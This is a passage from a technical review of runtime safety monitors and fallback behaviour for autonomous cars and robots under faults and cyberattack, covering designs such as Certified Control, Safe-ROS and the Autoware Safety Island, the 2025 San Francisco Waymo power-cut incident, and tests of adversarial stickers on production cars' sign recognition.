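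The monitor limited the rover to 1.5 metres per second near an obstacle and 1 metre per second when it was nearer, and stopped it when it was very close. Even at requested speeds close to its maximum of about 3 metres per second, the rover stopped before it reached a wall. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the stop command came within 100 milliseconds, the time of one LiDAR scan. In a simulated attack, an outside user doubled the neural network's speed requests. The monitor reduced them near the walls, and the rover finished the course.

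This attack changed only the requested speed, and Nesti and colleagues concede that it might not count as a proper cyberattack. The monitor's protection depends on the hypervisor, and they did not test whether malicious software could break out of its virtual machine. They also made the safety zones at the sides smaller than those in front, because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many needless stops. They justified this partly by noting that the neural network never requests more than 1 metre per second, but the simulated attack removed that limit. The rover came to no harm, but a monitor's safety margins should not depend on the software it supervises working correctly.

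### Evidence that the monitor can check

Jackson and colleagues doubt that a monitor with its own simplified perception is enough for a car. It would have to be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary, and prevent collisions across a wide range of ordinary conditions. These aims conflict in snow. A monitor that treats every nearby reflection as an obstacle will brake for snowflakes, but if it ignores a small share of reflections, it may miss a motorcycle. An algorithm that can tell snowflakes from a motorcycle makes the monitor harder to verify.

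The Certified Control design leaves the difficult work to the main software but requires it to send the safety monitor a certificate with each proposed action. The certificate contains sensor readings signed by the sensor itself as evidence. The main software can choose which readings to include, but it can't alter them without invalidating the signature.

To continue straight ahead, for example, the main software submits LiDAR points as its certificate. A beam that returned from an object 40 metres away must have had a clear path for 40 metres. The monitor checks that every point is beyond the stopping distance, that the points extend to the edges of the lane, and that the gaps between them are too small to hide an obstacle of a given size. If the main software leaves out the points that fell on a real obstacle, the monitor detects the gap and rejects the certificate.

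Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car, using confetti as snow and plastic cables as fallen branches. The monitor accepted certificates in the simulated snow, but rejected them when the researchers made the main software wrongly discard the reflections from the cables. The researchers proved the monitor's 32 lines of code correct by hand. The software that produced the certificates had 2,162 lines, all but 98 of them from two general-purpose libraries.

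Signing does not protect against sensor spoofing, because a spoofed LiDAR signs its false readings too. However, requiring evidence of a clear road helps when a laser only removes points, as when it hid the mock car in the tests by Sato and colleagues. A Certified Control monitor detects the gap in the points and does not let the car continue.

The same requirement is a problem on an open road, where a beam that hits nothing may return no point. A full-size system would need another kind of evidence for those directions. The LiDAR certificate also can't rule out a tall, very thin obstacle, and it treats a paper bag like a rock of the same size. A bug in the main software that prevents a valid certificate can stop the car on an empty road.

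### Machine-learning outputs inside the monitor

A monitor that ignores the main software entirely can be very cautious. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, started from an earlier design, Perception Simplex, whose monitor finds obstacles in LiDAR data with a conventional geometric algorithm. Its designers can guarantee that it detects any obstacle at distance x whose height y satisfies

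y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The guarantee implies a maximum safe speed, since the car has to be able to stop within the distance at which detection is certain. But the monitor has no information about lanes, so it may also brake hard for an obstacle in the next lane.

The main neural network detects lanes, but safety standards normally keep such unverified outputs out of a monitor. Bansal and colleagues worked out when a monitor can use them and still keep its safety guarantee. They drew the driving software as a graph in which arrows show how a fault in one function can cause a fault in another. The monitor may use an output if no path connects it, in either direction, with the obstacle detector that the monitor backs up. This rules out outputs that feed into the detector, because one fault could then cause errors in both the detector and the monitor.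 It also rules out outputs that depend on the detector, because using them would create a loop that the analysis doesn't cover.

In simulation, researchers made the neural network miss a parked obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the unmonitored car crashed in all ten runs, but the car always stopped when monitored by either Perception Simplex or the version with lane information. When the obstacle was in a neighbouring lane, the car finished its route in one of ten runs with Perception Simplex. It finished seven with the lane-information version, because that version released the throttle instead of braking for most such obstacles. In a separate simulator, the monitor could also send a missed obstacle's location back to the planner, which then found a way past it in 29 of 39 runs.

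The stated assumptions are demanding, as they require all sensors to work, the lane lines to be correct and no obstacle to move towards the car. A car travelling at 15 metres per second that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared takes 3 seconds to stop. In that time, an oncoming car travelling at a steady 15 metres per second covers 45 metres.

The independence condition was also made for faults, not for adversaries. Let f₁ be the chance that wrong lane lines cause a failure directly, f₂ the chance that a missed obstacle does, and f₃ the chance that wrong lane lines mislead the monitor. If the lane lines are wrong and the obstacle is missed, the risk of failure is

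f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃

If f₃ is 1, this becomes f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂, which is the risk without any monitor. Bansal and colleagues exclude this double failure from the guarantee, which is reasonable for accidental faults. But in their simulation, a single neural network produced both outputs, so an adversary who controlled it could falsify both at once.

### Separating and isolating programs

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a stop function for a robot that inspects nuclear sites. A small safety program reads the LiDAR data and requests a stop when an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. A second program, the interceptor, normally forwards the navigation software's speed commands to the wheels, but sends zero speed while a stop request is active. In laboratory tests with cones and barrels, the robot stopped every time an obstacle came within that distance.

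Benjumea and colleagues also used formal tools to prove that whenever the safety program registers an obstacle as too close, it eventually registers that the robot has stopped. The proof doesn't limit how long this takes, and a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second covers 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second. They verified the interceptor's logic in a model without the ROS connections, so that proof doesn't show that other programs can't send commands to the wheels.

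In the prototype, the safety program and the navigation software run on the same computer and read the same LiDAR topic. One false message on that topic could mislead both, as in the lorry example. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that a final version should separate the two systems, ideally with different processors and redundant sensors.

*Guardauto* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) is designed to limit the damage from a compromised program, rather than to monitor the car's movements. It divides an early version of Autoware into nine partitions, each a virtual machine or a container (a lighter form of isolation). A guard outside each partition checks its memory and processor use, which programs are running, and the requests they make to the operating system. If something looks abnormal, the guard restarts the partition or starts a backup. It first checks whether a partition that supplies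 data has also failed, so that it doesn't restart a healthy program that received bad input.

Guardauto restored normal messages after an attack that used up the localisation partition's memory and after a crash in sensor fusion. It found the original source of the failure in all five simulated combinations. The isolation added 0.23 milliseconds to the delay of a position message, but starting a fresh partition took 4.64 seconds on average, during which a car at 15 metres per second travels about 70 metres. Cheng and colleagues assumed 0.65 seconds for a backup that is already running, during which the same car travels about 10 metres.

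The guards detect programs that behave abnormally, so they would miss one that publishes a wrong position while its memory use and system requests look normal. The design assumes the underlying operating system and the hypervisor are trustworthy, and it does not cover physical attacks on sensors.

### The Autoware Safety Island

An experimental Autoware design seems to provide the separation that Safe-ROS lacks. The Autoware Foundation's *Collaborative Blueprint for Safe and Secure Mixed-Critical Orchestration in Autonomous Vehicles* describes a Safety Island, a "physically and logically isolated" subsystem for supervision, fallback control and emergency actuation. If perception or planning fails, the subsystem is supposed to take over until the car reaches a safe state.

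Autoware Foundation's *Overview* describes software with a narrower role, which runs Autoware's controller on an Arm processor designed for safety functions. Autoware Foundation's *Architecture* shows that this processor and the main computer use separate DDS domains, which are numbered groups whose members discover only one another. A bridge program on the main computer copies selected topics between the two domains.

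Autoware Foundation's *DDS topics* lists five inputs that cross the bridge: the planned trajectory, the car's position and velocity, its acceleration, its steering angle, and the operating mode. The control command returns over the same bridge.

This arrangement protects the controller's calculation. If a perception program crashes or uses up the main computer's memory, the controller still has its own processor and memory. A software bug on the main computer can't directly overwrite the controller's data, and most of Autoware's topics never reach the island.

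The island does not protect the controller's inputs or its output from a compromised main computer. A false position or a trajectory that leads into a lorry would cross the bridge like any other message, and the controller would act on it as usual. The island cannot check the trajectory because it receives no camera images, LiDAR data or object list. An attacker who controls the main computer could also change the controller's command on its way back.

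A separate DDS domain is not access control. Arm's *Message Converter*, the design document for a related demonstration, explains that the domains are separate because the island has limited memory and each additional DDS participant uses some of it. Its entry on spoofing reads: "The origin of the incoming messages does not matter." That may be acceptable for a program that only converts message formats in a demonstration, but a safety monitor needs to authenticate its sources.

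The island calculates commands less often than ordinary Autoware, every 150 milliseconds instead of every 30, so a car at 15 metres per second travels 2.25 metres between commands. The controller skips a round if an input is missing and won't publish a command that is more than half a second old, so another component has to stop the car when the commands cease.

To supervise an untrusted main computer, the island would need its own connections to at least one suitable sensor and to the vehicle interface. The table compares what each design depends on.

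| Design | What the safety component reads | What has to be trustworthy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nesti and colleagues' rover | A LiDAR that only the safe side can reach | LiDAR, hypervisor, motor interface |
| Certified Control | Readings signed by the sensor and selected by the main software | Sensors and their keys, monitor, actuators |
| Synergistic Simplex | LiDAR data, plus lane lines from the main software | Sensors, lane lines, brakes |
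| Safe-ROS prototype | The same LiDAR topic as the navigation software | LiDAR topic, shared computer, ROS |
| Guardauto | Resource use, running programs, system requests | Host operating system, hypervisor, sensors |
| Safety Island, as documented | Trajectory, position and vehicle state from the main computer | Main computer and its bridge |

### Design principles

A monitor needs a path to its sensors that the main software can't alter, and that path must carry enough data for the monitor to make its own decision. Al-Eryani shows that in a simulated network with six untrusted sources, a monitor with two trusted sources can tolerate only one false source. With a third trusted source, it can tolerate all six untrusted sources being false, because the trusted ones are enough to determine the state. A car's monitor needs little data if its task is small. To check whether the car can stop in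 time, it needs the distance to the nearest obstacle and the car's speed. The sources of this data must be independent of each other in the sense described in the previous section.

If the sensor can't have its own wire to the monitor, it should sign its data before the data reaches any shared computer. The signature should also cover a timestamp or counter, as in AVGuardian and SecOC, so that an attacker can't replay an old scan of an empty road.

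The monitor must also be the last component to handle a command before it reaches the actuators, since any program or device that can change the command after approval can undo the check. Because false commands on the CAN bus bypass software checks such as Autoware's command gate, the brakes and steering should accept driving commands only from the monitor. This requires message authentication on the bus with keys that the main computer doesn't hold.

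For the same reason, the monitor needs credentials that it doesn't share with the main computer. The software update channel also needs protection, because without cryptographic checks an update could replace the monitor altogether. The Autoware Foundation's blueprint includes over-the-air updates of the Safety Island's own software, with these checks and a way to return to an earlier version.

The interface between the two sides should be narrow. In the rover, the safe side sent three distances and received two numbers, so engineers could list everything that might cross. Long messages of variable size leave more room for error. Arm's converter silently drops the extra elements when an array is too long. A monitor should instead reject the whole message, because the missing part of a trajectory may be where the car stops.

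Messages from the main software should be able to make the monitor stricter but never more lenient. If the main camera detects a pedestrian that the monitor's LiDAR has missed, the monitor can add the pedestrian to its list at little risk. No message should be able to remove an obstacle that the monitor has found. Synergistic Simplex deliberately breaks this rule, because its lane lines are there to let the monitor disregard obstacles. A similar restriction should apply to the monitor's control of the car. If it can brake or lower the speed but can't accelerate, a fault in the monitor may cause a needless stop but not a high-speed crash. Steering is harder to restrict this way, because a car in a bend has to keep steering.

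The car has to respond safely when the monitor's messages stop. In Safe-ROS, the interceptor resumes normal driving when stop requests cease, so it treats a crashed safety program the same as a clear path. It is safer for the monitor to send permissions to continue that each expire after, say, 0.2 seconds, and for the car to begin its fallback if no new permission arrives. At 15 metres per second, the car travels 3 metres before a permission expires.

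Finally, the designers should write down every assumption and the exact property that the monitor guarantees. Stating the property matters because a working monitor can miss faults it was not designed to detect. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty high-level commands, such as to skip a required checkpoint or enter a restricted area. Monitors that checked only for driving hazards such as collisions detected none of these faults. With a standard Simplex monitor, the car completed about 44% of its missions, the same as with no monitor. A monitor that also checked whether the mission was still possible raised this to 73%.

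### A stopping-distance check

Suppose a monitor has to ensure that the car can stop before a stationary obstacle. With speed v, a delay of T seconds before the brakes take effect, and braking at a, the car needs

d = vT + v²/2a

A car moving at 15 metres per second travels 7.5 metres during a 0.5-second delay and another 18.75 metres while braking at 6 metres per second squared, so it stops in about 26.3 metres.

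The monitor has only measurements of speed and distance. If the true speed may be 0.5 metres per second higher than the reading, the monitor must use 15.5 metres per second, which gives 7.75 + 20.02, or 27.8 metres. If the obstacle may also be 2 metres closer than the LiDAR reading, the monitor must require a measured distance of at least 29.8 metres.

Without these allowances, the monitor would accept a measured distance of 28 metres. With both errors at their worst, the obstacle would be 26 metres away and the car would need 27.8 metres to stop. The car would hit the obstacle at about 4.6 metres per second, or 17 km/h.

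The check takes only a few lines of code that engineers can verify easily, but its assumptions about the world are harder to guarantee. If a wet road limits braking to 4 metres per second squared, the required distance rises from 29.8 to 39.8 metres, far more than both measurement errors add together. The 0.5-second delay has to cover the time between LiDAR scans, the monitor's calculation and the response of the brakes. In a bend, the nearest object straight ahead may be a roadside wall that the car will never reach, so the monitor also needs reliable information about where the road goes.

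### Barrier functions and bounded error

The stopping-distance check gives a yes or a no. A control barrier function turns the same idea into a rule for how hard to brake. It is a quantity h that is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. Here h can be the distance left over after a full stop:

h = d − vT − v²/2a

where d is now the distance to the obstacle. The rule allows h to shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero:

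rate of change of h ≥ −αh

The constant α sets how early the car begins to slow down. If the car brakes at u, h changes at the rate −v + u(T + v/a), so the rule requires

u ≥ (v − αh)/(T + v/a)

At 15 metres per second, with α equal to 1 per second, the denominator is 3. The filter requires no braking at 41.3 metres from the obstacle, 3 metres per second squared at 32.3 metres, and 5 at 26.3 metres, which is still within the assumed limit of 6. The main software can brake harder than the filter requires, but not more gently.

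As in the simpler check, measurement error means the monitor has to keep the measured state inside a smaller set so that the true state stays inside the original one. In the example, h calculated from the measurements must be at least 3.5 metres, the difference between 29.8 and 26.3. At a reported distance of 32.3 metres, the car must then brake at 4.2 metres per second squared instead of 3.

*Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) proves a general result of this kind for systems with limited actuator strength. As long as the estimated state remains in the reduced set, the true state remains in the safe set, and a safe command always exists. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) describes an alternative that adds a term for the error to the barrier rule. According to *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation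 Error* (2026), the many methods for bounded errors all modify the safety condition to allow for the difference between the true and estimated states.

A filter's safety margin can vary by location. *GUARDIAN* (2026) tested a filter on a vehicle whose position estimate came from a perception model under attack. The attack shifted the estimate towards the centre of a circular safe area while the vehicle drifted outwards. An ordinary safety filter did not keep the vehicle inside the area. GUARDIAN's filter kept it inside in every run because it calculated how much an attack could distort the estimate at each location and used a larger margin where the possible distortion was greater.

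### Cost, caution and unbounded errors

A separate monitor adds expense, takes up space and uses electrical power. Nesti and colleagues reduced the hardware cost by running the monitor on the same board as the system it checks, but their design depends on the hypervisor. Verification can cost more than hardware. Jackson and colleagues cite an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines whose proof took 25 to 30 person-years. This favours a very small monitor, such as their 32-line one, but someone still has to establish that the sensors' internal software and the brake controllers work.

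Excess caution is a more serious objection, because a monitor that often stops the car unnecessarily is itself dangerous and gives the operator a reason to switch it off. At 15 metres per second, a required distance of 29.8 metres is a two-second gap, which many drivers don't keep in dense traffic. The check treats the vehicle ahead as a stationary obstacle. If the monitor could assume that this vehicle is also travelling at 15 metres per second and brakes at no more than 8 metres per second squared, the vehicle would need 14.1 metres to stop, and the required gap would fall to 15.7 metres. The smaller gap is safe only if both assumptions hold, and the braking limit doesn't hold if the vehicle ahead hits something.

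A better backup can also reduce needless interventions. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that a Simplex system can give the main controller only as much freedom as its backup's certified recovery region allows. The paper's method therefore switches between several backups and calculates the region for the current conditions. In tests, it kept a real robot safe when the researchers injected faults.

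The hardest problem for a safety monitor is that a spoofed reading can be wrong by any amount. A margin of 2 metres is enough for a LiDAR with ordinary noise, but it gives no protection if a false message puts a lorry 200 metres away instead of 20. The bound on the error has to come from something the adversary can't change, such as a second, independent sensor. If the LiDAR reports 40 metres and the radar reports 28, the monitor can use the smaller number. This is safe as long as at least one reading is genuine and within its error bound. But a false obstacle reported by either sensor can then stop the car.

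A monitor can work out every state that could explain the data and hand control to the backup if any of them is too close to the limit. Al-Eryani proves that this always preserves safety if the noise is bounded, the adversary controls no more than an assumed number of sources, and the monitor switches in time. In one simulated attack, a monitor that relied on a single explanation chosen by the adversary never intervened, and the system left the safe region at step 16. The monitor that checked every explanation switched to the backup at step 13 and kept the system safe. A third monitor, which did not rely on any single explanation, also kept it safe but switched at step 5.

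If the genuine data fits too many explanations, however, the cautious monitor will keep the system on its backup all the time. Even with better data, an attacker who can push the system towards its limit can force it onto the backup at will. An attacker can therefore still interrupt normal driving in a car with a sound monitor, so the backup has to be safe in traffic as well as on an empty test track.

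## What should the car do once it distrusts its data?

When a plausibility check or safety monitor shows that some data are unreliable, the car is still moving. It has to act within a second or so, using other data that may also be false. The car can stop, but stopping has its own dangers, and stopping well also requires trustworthy data.

### Why stopping is not always safe

Most alarms will be false, so a car that stops at every alarm will usually endanger the traffic behind it needlessly. Once stopped, it is an obstacle. A driver who approaches it at 30 metres per second, reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 45 + 75 = 120 metres to stop. A car stopped just past a bend or the top of a hill may not be visible from that far away.

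The attacker may also want the vehicle to stop. In *SpecGuard*, a paper on drones and rovers, Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024) point out that a drone that lands whenever it detects an attack may come down somewhere dangerous or be captured by the attacker. A driverless car that stops in a tunnel or outside a fire station can do harm without hitting anything, so designers can't assume that every stop is safe.

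The state the car should reach is called the minimal risk condition. The term covers where a vehicle stops, and what it does while stopped, when "a given trip cannot or should not be continued" (Stanford CIS, 2022). The same article describes a proposal to rank stopping places, from an active traffic lane through narrow and wide shoulders to a parking lot. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wants the definition to include a minimum standard. He says that if a car simply pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, its makers should arguably classify it as level 3, the level at which a human must still be ready to take over.

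### What each response still needs

The car has milder options than an emergency stop, but each depends on some data.

| Response | Data it still needs | What can happen if those data are false too |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drop one source | Other independent sources, and a correct diagnosis | The car discards a true source and follows the false one |
| Slow down | Its own speed, the lane, the traffic behind | It stays too fast, or slows in front of a vehicle it hasn't detected |
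| Widen safety margins | Distances whose errors have a known limit | The error exceeds the wider margin |
| Pull over | Position, road edge, vehicles beside and behind | It steers into another vehicle or off the road |
| Stop in lane | Speed, heading, position in the lane | It drifts out of the lane while braking |
| Brake hard | Speed, and a steering angle that suits the road | It stops in a bad place, or leaves the road in a bend |

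Pulling over usually leaves the car in the best place but needs the most data. An emergency stop needs the least, so it is the natural last resort. A draft international standard, BSI's *ISO/NP 23793-1 Intelligent transport systems*, covers two of the simplest manoeuvres, the straight stop and the in-lane stop. As the names suggest, only the in-lane stop requires the car to know where its lane goes.

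A gentle manoeuvre also takes longer, so the car has to rely on doubtful data for longer. Suppose a car has dropped its position source, can't detect the lane lines, and steers by a heading that is wrong by one degree. It drifts sideways by about 1.7 centimetres for every metre it travels, so if it has 0.8 metres of room on that side, it leaves its lane after about 46 metres. From 15 metres per second, the car stops within its lane if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, which takes about 19 metres, but leaves the lane if it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, which takes about 56 metres.

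Slowing down early leaves more room for error. In the stopping-distance check described earlier, a car needs 26.3 metres at 15 metres per second but only 13.3 metres at 10 metres per second. Tsai and Hariri simulated faulty high-level commands, with slower lane-following as the fallback. With a monitor that checked only the current state of the mission, the car switched to the fallback about 30 times per run but completed no more missions than without a monitor. With a monitor that predicted the consequences of each command, it switched about 5 times per run and completed more missions. The fallback therefore worked better when it came early, before the mission had become impossible. However, these monitors had true data about the car and the road, which a car under attack may not have.

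### Autoware's minimal risk manoeuvres

Autoware's *Fail-safe* describes three manoeuvres: a comfortable stop, pulling over, and an emergency stop. The car can switch from either of the first two to an emergency stop, but not back. The default launch settings turn off pulling over, so the car stops wherever it is on the road.

The documentation defines the emergency stop as stopping "with as much deceleration as possible", but Autoware's *mrm_emergency_stop_operator* has a default target of only 2.5 metres per second squared, and the braking builds up at 1.5 metres per second cubed. From a steady 15 metres per second, the car would take almost 7 seconds and 57 metres to stop. A safety monitor that relied on this stop but assumed braking at 6 metres per second squared would intervene far too late. Developers can change the defaults, but they have to make the monitor's assumed braking match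 the car's actual braking.

The manoeuvre also starts from the controller's last command, so a false command still affects the beginning of the stop. If that command was to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, the braking takes 3 seconds to reach full strength. The documented settings specify braking but no steering target, so developers should test what the wheels do when the stop begins in a bend.

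The node that selects the manoeuvre also depends on messages. According to Autoware's *mrm_handler*, it reads which manoeuvres are available and uses the localisation output to decide whether the car has stopped. A false availability message could make it choose a manoeuvre that can't work, and a false speed could make it wrong about whether the car is still moving. If the availability messages stop for more than half a second, the car makes an emergency stop. This is a sensible response to a crashed program, but it also means that interrupting one topic can stop the car, so that topic needs as much protection as the command topic.

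Other applications can also request a minimal risk manoeuvre. Each request includes a user name so that Autoware can tell the applications apart, but the name does not control which applications can make requests.

Autoware returns to its normal state when the problem clears, so the car might brake and set off again several times if a fault or false message comes and goes. Developers can make the handler stay in the emergency state instead, which seems wiser after a suspected attack, although the car may then block its lane until someone intervenes. If a manoeuvre fails, Autoware enters a separate state in which the vehicle "is still in an unsafe condition". The car can try again from there, but the design has no stronger manoeuvre than the emergency stop.

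### Recovery without stopping

Some researchers try to keep the vehicle on its mission using the remaining data. Two systems from 2024 show how this can work. The first is DeLorean, presented in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*. Earlier methods cut off every sensor after an alarm and steered by the vehicle's past states. In one test of such a method, a drone ignored all five of its sensors when false data affected only two. It climbed to 18 metres instead of 10, and after a second attack it landed 15 metres from its target.

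After an alarm, DeLorean examines how errors in the vehicle's estimated position, speed and orientation have grown, and uses a probabilistic graph to find the sensors most likely to have caused them. It removes only those sensors and reconstructs the missing values from states recorded before the attack. Because an attack may start well before the alarm, it leaves out recent records that may already contain false data. The diagnosis had a true-positive rate of 96% and a false-positive rate of 5%. A false alarm from the detector led to a recovery only if the diagnosis also found a sensor giving false data, so DeLorean made about a quarter as many needless recoveries as other diagnosis methods. On four real and two simulated vehicles, it recovered from 93% of attacks on several sensors.

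SpecGuard, from the same research group, reconstructs data as DeLorean does but replaces the vehicle's ordinary controller during an attack. Dash and colleagues trained the new controller in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. They wrote the mission's rules, such as keeping away from obstacles and staying inside a boundary, as formulas about the vehicle's behaviour over time. The reward fell gradually as the vehicle came closer to breaking a rule, so the controller learned to correct its course early. With a pass-or-fail reward, the vehicle broke about 25% of the rules even without an attack, but with the graded reward it broke none. In a second stage of training, an opposing program learned to choose attacks that made the controller fail.

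In simulation, SpecGuard recovered in 92% of missions with large false values and 90% of those with small, gradual ones. None of the failures under large false values ended in a collision. A real drone recovered in 18 of 20 missions and a real rover in all 20, though even the rover's result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%.

In the same simulations, DeLorean recovered in only about 46% of missions with large false values, half the rate in its own paper. This is most likely because the original tests assumed no obstacles in the vehicle's path, while many of the later missions had them. In the later tests, 81% of DeLorean's failures were collisions. A recovery rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the obstacles in the test.

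Newer methods, such as Tan and colleagues' safety filter for drones and the 2026 method of switching between several backups (both described earlier), are designed to give firmer guarantees.

### From drones and rovers to cars

SpecGuard counts a recovery as successful if the vehicle ends within 5 metres of its target. That suits a drone over open ground, but a car 5 metres off target could be in the wrong lane, since a traffic lane is about 3.5 metres wide. SpecGuard also requires the vehicle to stay more than 5 metres from obstacles, which a car in a city can't do because it constantly passes closer than that to other vehicles.

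The vehicles also depend on different data. Zhang, Luo and colleagues explain that drones and rovers mostly plan around local obstacles, whereas self-driving cars locate themselves on detailed maps and must also track and predict other road users. Reconstructing a vehicle's own speed from its past states doesn't show whether a cyclist has moved into its path. Dash and colleagues exclude attacks on LiDAR, radar and cameras because those attacks target cars. They also exclude attacks on software and communication channels, and assume that the part of the system containing SpecGuard is trustworthy. A car with a compromised network would need a separate defence to make that assumption hold.

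SpecGuard is designed for one false sensor at a time. When two were false at once, the drone broke its mission rules in 24% of cases, nearly twice the usual rate. A single compromised computer that publishes data from several sensors could cause this.

If its gyroscope fails, a car may have more time than a drone to compare its remaining data sources, because the car won't fall over. A drone needs motion data to stay in the air, and its stabilising loop may run 400 times a second.

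### Help from a distance

A driverless car that is unsure can ask a remote assistant, who looks at the car's data and confirms or suggests an action. This helps when the car can't interpret an unusual scene, but if a compromised program has altered the camera images, the assistant may see the same false scene as the car. The assistant therefore needs evidence that doesn't pass through the suspect program, such as images signed by the camera itself or reports from other vehicles.

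The link between the car and the assistant needs authentication in both directions and protection against someone resending old answers. Even authenticated advice can be unsafe, because the assistant can be mistaken or an attacker can take over the assistant's computer. The car's safety monitor should therefore still be able to reject an unsafe action, whoever proposes it. As Smith points out, this means a car may reject all of the assistant's suggestions and stay where it is. The car also needs a fallback that works if the link fails.

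Remote assistance can also fail when too many cars ask for help at once. If 800 cars each asked for help once an hour and each request took one minute, 14 assistants would be just enough. If an unusual event made every car ask six times an hour, the cars would need 80 assistants, and a team of 20 could answer only a quarter of the requests.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, many traffic lights in San Francisco went dark because a fire at an electricity substation, not an attack, had cut power to almost a third of the city. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they can proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge in these requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion.

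Waymo (2026) gave the figures in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help, totaling at least 53 hours. Not all of these stops were at dark signals, and some were due to ordinary traffic. In more than 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. Requests rose well above the usual volume at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

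*Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, an account by the county's transportation authority (SFCTA), reports that at least three Waymo cars also directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. In such a case, each car may be following a cautious rule while the fleet as a whole creates a danger. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the road could depend on which car moved first.

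The power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The cars may therefore have lost contact with their assistants, but Waymo blames the backlog, and the large share of cars that later drove on fits that explanation better than a lasting loss of contact. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the problems began.

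Faults inside the cars can also stop a fleet. AP reports that more than 100 robotaxis halted in the Chinese city of Wuhan, some in fast-moving traffic. In preliminary findings, police attributed the halt to a "system malfunction".

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as having a power cut, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. This should shorten the queue of requests, but the marking is a message that changes the behaviour of many cars at once. A false marking could lead cars to proceed without asking at junctions where they should ask, so the system needs to authenticate each marking strongly and check it against what each car detects at the junction.

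## How exposed are cars on public roads, and what do the rules require?

During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars made 1,593 long stops without anyone attacking them. It is harder to establish how easily an attacker could cause similar trouble with false messages, because most experiments used simulators, model cars or research vehicles.

| Setting | What happened | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
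| Simulation | False commands within openpilot's limits led to accidents in 44.5% of runs | The simulated driver ignored the view through the windscreen |
| Small laboratory car | The QCar2 crashed or missed a stop sign after messages sent with stolen credentials | Simple controller, one trial of each kind |
| Full-size research vehicle | Cars running Autoware hit a mock car and stopped for phantom objects | Speeds of 15 km/h or less |
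| Production car | Researchers controlled brakes and steering over the CAN bus | The best-known demonstrations are more than ten years old |
| Driverless fleet | 829 Waymo cars operated in the area of the power cut that day, and many blocked traffic | No attacker, so no evidence about false messages |

There is less evidence from more realistic settings. The 829 cars, which belonged to one company and were in part of one city, also give an idea of scale.

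### Traffic signs and four production cars

The best recent test on production cars is *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), which tested attacks on four recent models from leading brands on the US market. Earlier tests covered only one car model at a time, including *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), which reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system.

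The researchers drove each car towards stop signs or 25 mph speed-limit signs carrying printed stickers meant to stop software from recognising the sign. They reproduced three designs from earlier research, each in two versions. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which made 30 combinations of car, sign and sticker. The team ran each combination three times.

The car missed the sign every time in two of the 30 combinations, both involving stop signs and the same car, and recognised it every time in the other 28. The stickers' overall success rate was therefore 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers against software for which the stickers had not been designed. Poor copies are unlikely to explain the gap, because when the team repeated the original tests, its stickers succeeded in 60.5% to 98.7% of cases, about as often as the originals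 or more often.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the cars' memory explains much of the difference. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still remembered it. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker has to work at every moment the car might detect it. Suppose there are ten such moments and the sticker has an independent 90% chance of working at each. The car then misses the sign on only about 35% of approaches (0.9¹⁰).

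Memory makes false signs a bigger problem, though, because a single false detection is enough for the car to store one. If each of the ten moments has a 10% chance of producing a false detection, the car remembers a sign that isn't there in 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, of approaches. A car that remembers signs should therefore require several detections before it stores one. Otherwise, a single spoofed message from a compromised detector could also affect the car long after it was sent.

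However, memory can't be the whole explanation, because the car without it resisted all the stickers and the only car that missed any signs had memory.

For safety, the team also drove at only 5 mph, on the roof of a car park. They started about 50 metres from each sign, so the cameras had some 22 seconds to detect it. At 30 mph they would have had less than 4 seconds, and the stickers might have worked more often. Three runs per combination are also too few to rule out that a sticker often works, because one that worked 60% of the time would still fail all three runs in about 6% of such tests.

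The team estimates that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is too high because it counts every car sold by five brands, while the team tested one model from each of four. The team also measured what the car displayed to its driver, not whether the car braked. The study is good evidence that laboratory success rates don't hold for production cars, but it provides little evidence about false messages inside the car, which involve no camera or sticker.

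### Why real attacks are hard to count

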